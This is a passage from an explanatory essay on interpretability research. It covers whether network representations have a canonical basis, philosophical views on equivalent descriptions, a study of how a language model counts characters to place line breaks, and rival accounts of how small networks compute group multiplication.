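This works in general because two whitened versions of the same activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, and M transforms with them. Its eigenvectors, the directions along which it only stretches, therefore define the same axes in both versions. These axes are unique up to sign, unless M stretches two directions equally, but they depend on the dataset. The derivation also assumes that activations and slopes are independent and that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

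A rule like this returns an answer even if the network's computation doesn't divide up that way. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that uses each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses the axes along which activations vary most.

In small image classifiers, the new basis needed fewer connections between layers to preserve accuracy, at every layer and for all five random seeds. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction, whereas PCA spread it over several. Setting that direction to the correct value for each image raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the classifier uses it to tell animals from vehicles. On modular addition, the basis left out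 more irrelevant directions than PCA, but its features weren't clearly easier to interpret.

On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the team could make little sense of most of the others, and PCA did about as well. So this rule produces a unique description of a language model but not an intelligible one, which may be because the assumption about the number of features fails for such a model.

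Another approach is to build the rule into training. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained to classify a new point from labelled points in the prompt. Neither the order of a point's coordinates nor the names of the classes have any meaning in this task, but ordinary training still produced weight matrices with little visible structure.

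They trained a second set of models in which every layer shuffles the feature and label coordinates before attention and restores the order afterwards. A fixed shuffle would achieve nothing, since the weights could absorb it. A new random shuffle on every pass forces the layer to work in all the orderings at once. The resulting weights were regular enough to read off an update rule:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ), X → X + α′AX, Y → Y + γ′AY

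X holds the features of the labelled points, and Y holds their labels. Each layer compares every pair of points by features and by labels, then adds to each point a weighted average of the points most like it. The model labels the new point by attending to the others in the same way.

But the shuffled model is a new network with its own weights, so the ordinary model may use a different rule. Lutz and colleagues checked that the two kinds of model agree in their predictions, in how they respond to small changes in the new point, and in which examples influence them most. Averaged over five training runs, the probabilities that the two kinds gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98 on 10,000 tasks. These checks show a close match in behaviour only. The models also have just one attention head per layer and no MLPs or normalization, and it is hard to say what the equivalent shuffles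 would be for ordinary language.

### Sparse dictionaries

Sparsity can also choose axes, because rotation does not preserve it. The vector (3, 0) has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), which has two. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, uses this. It turns an activation vector x into a long list f of non-negative numbers, mostly zeros, and adds up the matching dictionary directions to get an approximation x̂. Training minimizes

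‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S is a penalty for lists that are not sparse and λ sets its strength. Researchers call the entries of the list latents. Since x̂ is only close to x, an SAE gives an approximate account of the activations and not an exact re-description.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that its units do not break down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

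To check completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent whose direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. In one comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and on text containing the phrase, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, twice as much as the larger one's.

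Other latents in the larger SAEs had close counterparts in the smaller ones, sometimes several. Leask and colleagues explain this using the example of coloured shapes. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each object then activates two of them. If the dictionary instead has a latent for each of the nine combinations, each object activates only one, so the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". Enlarging the dictionary can therefore move its latents further from atomic units.

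They tested this by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. When a language model was given only descriptions of a latent's units, it picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the units may leave out some of what each latent contains.

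These results come from two models, and Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. But the results do show that this training objective does not by itself determine a single dictionary, because the analyst chooses the dictionary's size and the size changes the features.

### A random rotation between separately trained models

If training reliably favoured one description, networks trained separately on the same task should end up with the same one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tests this on models of two sizes. The small models have two layers and 104,448 parameters. They take strings of brackets as input and output each bracket's type, its nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. McCann trained five of them independently, and another five that share one model's input and output weights. The larger models are nine versions of Pythia-70m, a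 public language model with 71 million parameters, each trained from a different random seed.

McCann trained an SAE on one copy's residual stream, applied it to another's, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. In the small models, explained variance was negative at every internal site. In Pythia, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the output of the third layer onwards.

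He then used a single batch of inputs to find the rotation or reflection R that brings one copy's activations as close as possible to the other's, a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes. When he applied R first, the same SAE, without retraining, scored at least 0.965 at the internal sites of the small models and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia.

The fitted rotations look random. In d dimensions, the squared distance between a rotation R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2 tr(R). A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance should be close to √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. McCann measured an average of 31.99. R's eigenvalues, which give the angles through which it turns different planes, were also statistically indistinguishable from those of a random rotation.

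Neither test rules out that the copies share the same axes in a different order. A matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place, and the last to the front, also lies at exactly 32.00 from the identity, and its eigenvalues are spread just as evenly. A third measurement checked for this by finding the reordering of the axes closest to R. It was only about 7 per cent closer to R than the identity was, which is the improvement the same search would give for a random matrix.

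The restored reconstruction is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems, because in the small models the SAE also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. Much of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the overall shape of the two sets of activations. A stricter test is whether each latent responds to the same inputs in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, a large improvement but far from perfect agreement.

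The copies are also not reparameterizations of one another. McCann searched for the combination of reorderings, rescalings and rotations that best matched the small models' weights, and the remaining error was more than 260 times his threshold. The effects of removing components in one model correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. Since most of the small models behave almost identically, they are better thought of as similar functions with partly different internal workings.

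One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. When he trained a separate SAE on each copy, nearly all the dictionary directions at intermediate layers had a close match in the other copy without any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in Pythia. For two dictionaries of that size related by a random rotation, the average should be below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the part of the SAE that writes the reconstruction lines up across copies, while the part that reads the activations does not. But a reconstruction has to be in the same coordinates as the activations it copies. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random directions and many of these barely moved during training. Training the SAEs from different starting points would test this.

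McCann also took steering vectors from one small model and added them, unchanged, to others that shared its input and output weights. There were three outcomes:

- A vector that shifts the reported nesting depth worked almost equally well in the other models. The shared output weights fix its direction.
- A vector that suppresses the "invalid" signal needed about four times the dose.
- A vector that strengthens the signal for closing brackets did more to the other models than to its own. At low strength it had no effect on its own model but cut accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

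In Pythia, where the copies share no weights, all three vectors McCann tried changed the other copies' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as their own model's. He measured only the size of these changes, not their direction, so the vectors may simply have disrupted the other copies. McCann recommends rotating a vector before transferring it, but these experiments did not test that advice because they used unrotated vectors.

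Coordinates also drift during training. An SAE trained on one Pythia copy at step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the same copy at step 143,000, and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and nobody has repeated the study on models with billions of parameters.

### Special within a model, arbitrary across models

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that a basis can matter greatly inside one model and still be an accident of its training. He studied transformers with 125 million parameters. Turning the attention heads' value vectors in a trained model by 10 degrees towards the directions that the readout uses to score tokens did 64 times as much damage as a random turn of the same size. The damage almost disappeared when he stopped the heads from averaging over tokens. His explanation is that the model keeps its intermediate work out of those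 directions, because averaging there would blur its predictions.

Yet when Oskin lined up two separately trained models by their readouts, the directions they used for intermediate concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. He also drew a basis at random before training and added a loss term that encouraged the model to use it. The model adopted the basis and performed just as well.

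This fits a distinction between directions defined by their coordinates and those defined by their role. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the direction that the readout assigns to the token a model is about to predict. In all eighteen models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the structure of the residual stream depended on closeness to that direction. An analyst can find this direction in any model, although its coordinates will differ, so the description "the direction for the predicted token" carries over between models, unlike "unit 217".

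The residual stream's own axes aren't completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through twelve language models from six families. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another, regardless of order, then measured the correlation between matched units on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all twelve pairs. They also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences slightly better than rotated axes did.

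McCann's tests could easily have missed a preference this weak, so the two studies don't contradict each other. More than 90% of the match between models remains after a random rotation. A claim about a single unit of the residual stream is therefore best read as a claim about one trained model, unless someone has checked it in others. A claim about a single ReLU unit has a stronger basis because the architecture fixes the unit's axis, although its index is still arbitrary.

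## The view that equivalent descriptions are tools with different uses

People often keep using two descriptions even when they know the two are equivalent. An engineer may switch between Cartesian and polar coordinates several times in one calculation without asking which is real. On the third view, interpretability researchers should treat descriptions of a circuit the same way and pick whichever suits the job. It is hard to say what makes a description suitable, and whether the choice reflects more than habit.

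### Three accounts of what a reformulation is worth

In *Symmetry and Reformulation*, the philosopher Josh Hunt (2022) asks what people gain by reformulating a problem they can already solve. According to instrumentalism, the gain is purely practical, because the new form may be faster, simpler or more familiar. According to fundamentalism, a reformulation can be progress because it describes reality more fundamentally. Hunt defends a position between the two, conceptualism. In his view, a reformulation is valuable when, unlike a change of symbols, it provides a different plan for solving the problem, one that requires people to know different things.

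Hunt's simplest example is the absolute value of a product, |xy|. One can multiply x by y, keeping track of both signs, and then drop the sign of the result. Or one can use the rule |xy| = |x||y| and ignore the signs from the start. In *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, Hunt uses the term "epistemic dependence relation" for a fact about what one needs to know, or what is enough to know, to solve a problem. He treats these relations as objective features of a formulation that don't depend on anyone's skills.

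Convenience depends on how a network's neurons are numbered. An engineer who has spent a month with one numbering will find a renumbered copy confusing, even though every inference about the network takes the same steps. An instrumentalist has to count the renumbering as a real loss, while a conceptualist considers it trivial.

### Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics

*Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* (Hunt, 2020) illustrates conceptualism with two forms of classical mechanics. The Lagrangian form describes a system by its positions and velocities, and the Hamiltonian by its positions and momenta. For a system with n coordinates, the Lagrangian form gives n equations containing accelerations, while the Hamiltonian gives 2n equations containing only first derivatives. For a large class of well-behaved systems, physicists can translate either form into the other without losing anything.

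For a planet of mass m at distance r and angle θ from a fixed sun, the two functions are

L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) − V(r)

H = pᵣ²/2m + p_θ²/2mr² + V(r)

A dot means a rate of change, V is the potential energy, and pᵣ and p_θ are the momenta that go with r and θ. The sun's pull depends only on distance, so θ itself appears in neither function, and the angular momentum p_θ therefore keeps a constant value ℓ. Replacing p_θ with ℓ in H leaves only r and pᵣ, so the problem has one moving coordinate instead of two. In L, however, θ̇ remains, and it varies because the planet goes round faster when it is closer to the sun.

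If a student eliminates θ̇ by substituting its value, ℓ/mr², into L, the resulting equation has the wrong sign in the term that keeps the planet from falling into the sun. The substitution works only after the student has derived the equations of motion, or with a corrected version of L. Both forms give the same orbits, but this step is safe in only one of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian form of mechanics is more fundamental. Hunt reports that North argues for the Hamiltonian, while Erik Curiel favours the Lagrangian because he thinks it encodes the constraints on a system's motion. A conceptualist can explain why both forms are worth learning without settling that dispute.

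### The explanationist objection

Kareem Khalifa holds that every philosophically significant difference in understanding why something happens is a difference in explanation. Hunt calls this explanationism. If two formulations describe exactly the same facts, they seem to offer the same explanation, so an explanationist will say they differ only in presentation.

Hunt agrees that equivalent descriptions give the same explanation but denies that they give the same understanding. Someone can understand an orbit through the Lagrangian but not through the Hamiltonian, and showing that the two are equivalent takes real work. The explanationist can answer that this person understands the planets and lacks only an understanding of Hamiltonians. To block this answer, Hunt proposes the bridge principle that a nontrivial difference in how someone understands an explanation makes a difference to how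 they understand the thing explained. He argues for this principle on the grounds that nobody can grasp an explanation without concepts in which to represent it.

This argument shows that some concepts are necessary. It less clearly shows that different concepts produce different understanding, since two people might reach the same understanding using different concepts.

An explanationist could instead deny that the two formulations give the same explanation, and side with North or Curiel on which formulation has priority. Hunt replies that explanationists can recast every supposed difference in understanding as a difference in explanation only if they accept many kinds of explanation, and that they must then also allow the interpretation on which the two formulations are fully equivalent.

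This dispute matters less for analyzing a circuit than for a theory of understanding, because an analyst can check whether a new description removes a variable from a calculation regardless of what philosophers call the benefit.

### Feynman on equivalent theories

Equivalent descriptions can also lead people to try different things next. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman said that theories with the same predictions are scientifically indistinguishable but "not psychologically identical" to someone trying to go beyond them, because they suggest different modifications.

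His example was quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. The usual form split the electromagnetic field into two parts, and observers moving at different speeds would split it differently, which made it hard to see that the theory agreed with relativity. Feynman had worked out a form in which the agreement was obvious. When Hans Bethe said in a lecture that he needed a way to make an infinite correction to the electron's mass finite, preferably without violating relativity, Feynman already knew one, which was to replace an infinitely sharp function in his equations with a slightly spread-out one. The correct calculation gave a finite result.

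Most of the ideas Feynman developed while working toward his final theory played no part in it, and he warned that a physicist who learns a peculiar viewpoint will probably gain nothing new from it. He advised that students as a group should know many formulations, so that someone has the right one when it is needed.

### Four descriptions of a character count

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed maximum width. They used several descriptions of this mechanism side by side.

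The model receives tokens, which don't include the number of characters in a line. In one test prompt, the maximum line length is 50 characters and the current line, which ends with "also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight are left, so the correct next token is a newline. To predict this, the model has to count the characters in the line, infer the maximum from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

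The team removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. The team found the character count in the residual stream after the first layers and described it in four ways.

They began with sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once. Ten of its ten million features track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts.

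For another description, they averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variance among these vectors. Within this subspace, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve, roughly like a helix, and the curve is a further description. Finally, they trained 150 probes, one for each possible count, which together turn an activation into a probability for every count. The probes' root mean square error is 5 characters.

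| Description | How the count appears | What the team used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sparse features | which features are active, and how strongly | finding the mechanism |
| Six-dimensional subspace | a point in the subspace | changing the count in experiments |
| Curve | a position along the curve | working out how attention heads build and compare counts |
| 150 probes | a probability for each count | analysing the weights of single heads |

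A simpler probe, which reads the count along one straight direction, reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This does not show that the model stores the count as a length along that direction. On a helix with coordinates (cos t, sin t, t), for example, the third coordinate gives t exactly, even though the curve also winds around in the other two. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, it would leave a typical error of about 5 characters, much like that of the 150 probes.

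### Detecting the end of the line by rotation

The model stores the line width on the newline tokens, along a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare the width with the count.

A circle is enough to show the principle. Place each count i at an angle of 2i degrees and each width k at 2k degrees. Suppose a head rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees and takes the dot product with the width, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. At character 42 of a 50-character line, the count moves from 84 to 94 degrees and the width is at 100, so the score is cos 6° = 0.99. At character 20 of the same line, the score is cos 50° = 0.64. At character 72 of an 80-character line, it is 0.99 again, so the head can use one rotation to detect the approaching end of a line of any width.

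This would not work if the model stored each number as a length along a single direction. The dot product would multiply the two numbers, giving 2,100 for the 50-character line and 5,760 for the 80-character line, so no single threshold could mark the end of both.

In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) compare the probe directions for count and width at a real boundary head. In the residual stream, the directions have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, which peaks when the count equals the width. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the maximum similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

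A supporter of the first view would point out that the cosine similarities inside the head depend on its coordinates, and that there is no fact about whether the head turns the count forward or the width back. The team also measured the attention weights, which don't depend on these choices, and found that each boundary head responds most strongly at its own distance from the end of the line.

The model needs several such heads. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it can't distinguish the two, but the sum of three heads' outputs separates all the values. After finding the first head, the team correctly predicted others, because a single head's output was too close to a straight line to produce the curve they expected. Thinking in terms of curves showed the researchers what to look for next, which is the kind of benefit Feynman had in mind.

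Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which means it would rank a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91 per cent of the time.

### Interventions on the count

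To find out whether the model uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues deleted its main directions from the activations of one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count directly at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

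These experiments are good evidence that the model uses this subspace to place line breaks. They don't favour the curve over the features, since both describe activity in the same subspace.

All four descriptions leave out where the counting heads start counting, and another experiment showed that a wrong starting point can cause errors. The team noticed that in listings of code changes, some of these heads attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. When they inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, but a few others, mainly from computer code, were also disruptive. Someone who knew only how the model stores the count could not have predicted these errors.

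### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues think that a description using discrete features may well be true and that automated methods can find it. But it breaks the computation into so many pieces that people's understanding of it becomes needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". For example, if ten features represent the count and ten represent the width, a boundary head's effect is a table of 100 interaction strengths, whereas in terms of the curves it is a rotation with a single offset.

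However, the simpler description didn't lead the team to the mechanism. At first they tried using only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They didn't expect the width to appear only on newline tokens, and they looked for the count along a single direction.

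An attribution graph, a diagram of how features excite or inhibit one another on a particular prompt, helped the team separate the count from the width and find the relevant heads. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the team tested them on text wrapped to known widths.

This history supports the view that different descriptions suit different stages of the work. But it is one team's recollection of one project, and the team had already learned from its failures when it turned to the features. A stronger test would be to give separate groups the same circuit and have each start with a different description.

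### How exact is the duality?

Gurnee and colleagues call the features and the curve dual views of the same object. They say the features describe the count completely "modulo reconstruction error", but an exactly equivalent description would have no such error.

The error arises because the weighted sum of two active features stays in the flat plane through their directions, while the real curve bends out of that plane. As a result, the reconstruction has a slight kink near each feature direction, where the active pair changes. The team found that the ten features still reproduced the 150 averages closely.

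The curve leaves out different information. The team built it from averages over lines of many widths, and it has only one parameter. The dictionary contains three features for counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the end of the line. The curve alone does not capture these distinctions. The 95 per cent figure also applies to the averages, and individual activations may vary in many other directions.

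The features and the curve are therefore approximate accounts that match closely on averaged data, but they are not equivalent in the way Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are. This weakens the study as evidence for the third view, since the descriptions may have had different uses partly because they contain different information. The features may have been better for discovery simply because they left less out.

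It is also unclear how often features divide a curve so neatly. In this study, dictionaries of different sizes split the count into similar ranges, unlike those that Leask and colleagues compared. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point from which to develop.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined the question more generally, using artificial data containing known shapes and activations from language models. A sparse autoencoder can capture a curve with a few features that are active along its whole length and act as axes, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, they found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution. They point out that an accurate reconstruction must preserve the curve's shape, so the problem is how the features are organized.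 An analyst looking at a single feature can't tell which others belong with it. They propose grouping features by how often they occur together or exclude one another, which recovered the original shapes in artificial data.

### Training a model towards an ideal curve

Researchers have since used the geometric description outside interpretability. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to move its internal character count closer to an ideal helix. Although they gave no feedback on where the model broke lines, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct answers.

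They did the same for questions such as "What month is four months after June?", where the ideal shapes are circles. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent that ordinary training achieved. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy to only 37.3 per cent. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most. Training towards the circles had therefore improved the model largely through changes outside them, so the description worked well as a training target even though it left out much of what the training did.

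Todd and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training but not with a target written in terms of discrete features. Their results therefore show that the curve is useful for this purpose, but not that it is more useful than discrete features.

### Telling a good description from a familiar one

Conceptualism lets proponents of the third view set aside mere familiarity, because what someone needs to know to solve a problem doesn't depend on what they are used to. It determines whether two descriptions differ in a way that matters, but it doesn't rank them.

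It also leaves open which quantities an analyst may take as given. In the two-unit example, p alone determines the output, but someone first has to add the activations a and b to get p. Likewise, the curve replaces a table of interactions with one offset, but only after researchers have labelled many tokens with their true counts and averaged the activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that don't correspond to a known continuous variable.

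A fair comparison would fix the task and the starting information in advance, then count both the work of translation and the errors for each description. Otherwise, analysts can make a favourite description look simple by moving the difficulty into the translation. The complexity tax is useful here, but Gurnee and colleagues don't give it a unit. Candidates include the number of parameters in a description and its error on new inputs. For small networks, researchers have also tried to measure how much an explanation shortens a proof of the model's accuracy.

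## The view that rival accounts are different hypotheses: networks that multiply group elements

Two analysts can explain the same trained network in different terms and both predict its answers correctly. On the fourth view, this doesn't show that their descriptions are equivalent, because they may make different claims about what happens between input and output. A suitable measurement can then show that one is wrong. Small networks that learn to combine the elements of a group are the best-studied case. Researchers can run such a network on every possible input, so the analysts can't be disagreeing about untested inputs.

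### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, where 10 + 3 = 1, the identity is 12, and the inverse of 3 is 9. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and any whole number n can take the place of 12.

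A subgroup is a part of a group that is a group in its own right. Under addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, because adding its members together always gives 0 or 3. Adding 1 to both members gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These two shifted copies and {0, 3} itself are the cosets of the subgroup, and together they divide up the whole group. Under addition modulo a prime number such as 59, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, so there are no useful cosets.

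The group S5 consists of the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. The 24 permutations that leave object 5 in position 5 form a subgroup. One of its cosets contains the 24 permutations that send object 5 to position 1.

A representation replaces each group element g with an invertible matrix ρ(g), so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). In addition modulo n, for example, the number k can become a rotation of the plane through k/n of a full turn. Its matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), with θ = 2πk/n. A turn through α followed by a turn through β is a turn through α + β, and multiplying the two matrices gives the familiar formulas

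cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

so a machine that can multiply sines and cosines can add.

For S5, each permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges the five coordinates of a vector. All these matrices leave the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) fixed, so the representation splits into that direction and the four-dimensional space perpendicular to it. The four-dimensional part, called the standard representation, is irreducible, meaning that it does not split any further. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The simplest are the trivial representation, which sends every permutation to 1, and the sign representation, which sends a permutation to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number.

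The trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries, is the character of g. It is largest when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. For a rotation through θ, it is 2 cos θ.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn addition modulo n usually arrange the numbers around a circle. They map each number a to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is the frequency. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute the sum of two numbers from their points.

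The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, multiplies the coordinates as in the formulas above to get the point at angle w(a + b). It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the rest. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

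The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, at 0.26 of the circle's radius from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees again. The score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The network needs only an absolute value for this, which ReLU neurons can easily provide, whereas the clock requires it to multiply its inputs. But the pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, because two numbers that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another.

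Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one that attended equally to both numbers and one with ordinary trainable attention. In the first, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they restricted the network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. In the second network, the score did not depend on a − b in this way. The network also responded differently to small changes in the two inputs, as the clock formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues concluded that a small change in architecture can lead a network to a different algorithm.

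Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two kinds of trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed all the neurons of each frequency together. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in these neurons' values before the ReLU, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints would. If the second network were a clock, its points should have formed a circle. Its neurons also fired most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which was supposed to identify a pizza. Across a sample of 703 trained networks, the inputs that activated neurons most strongly were almost indistinguishable between the two attention designs.

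They also prove a theorem about neurons whose input is the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. If the two waves always have the same phase, the neurons of one frequency trace out the disc. If the phases are independent, they trace out a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four coordinates to describe. Adding the coordinates in pairs flattens the torus into the disc, so the disc is a simplified version of the torus. A plain network forms a torus when it receives the two numbers' vectors end to end instead of added together.

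The theorem rules out the clock by assumption, because a wave in a plus a wave in b never contains the products that a clock needs. The case against the clock therefore rests on the measurements, which are strong for the neurons' inputs but don't by themselves explain why the final scores of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended so differently on a − b. Still, the dispute fits the fourth view. The clock and the pizza give the same answers to nearly every sum, but they predict different shapes inside the network, and researchers can check for those shapes.

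### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over S5. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks with separate embeddings for the left and right elements, one layer of ReLU neurons and a readout. They proposed that such a network combines a and b in three steps, whatever the group:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply these to get ρ(ab).
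3. The readout scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹. This is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, and therefore when c = ab.

For modular addition, ρ is a rotation and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Their main network had 128 neurons. The characters of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its 120 output scores. Seven neurons dealt only with the sign representation, 119 only with the standard representation, and two never fired. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect.

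This is good evidence that the product matters to the output, but it doesn't show how the neurons compute the product. In the standard neurons, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, and another 12 per cent matched none of the three matrices. Chughtai and colleagues guessed that the unmatched 12 per cent was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron tests whether the product lies in one particular coset:

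1. The embeddings give the neuron one number that depends only on which coset a is in, and another that depends only on which coset b is in.
2. The neuron adds the two numbers. They cancel exactly when ab is in the neuron's own coset.
3. If they don't cancel and the neuron fires, the readout lowers the scores of all the permutations in that coset.

The permutations that send object 5 to position 1 form a coset. In the product ab, b acts first. If b sends object 5 to position j, and a moves whatever is in position k to position 1, then ab sends object 5 to position 1 exactly when j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the left number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k = 1 to 5, and the right number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5, so their sum is zero only when j = k. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed to detect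 them. There are 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a position, and their results together identify the permutation.

They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons met their criterion for following the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that didn't meet it didn't change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. The readout weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4 per cent, compared with −0.2 per cent for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same kind, even though the latter often belonged to the same representation.

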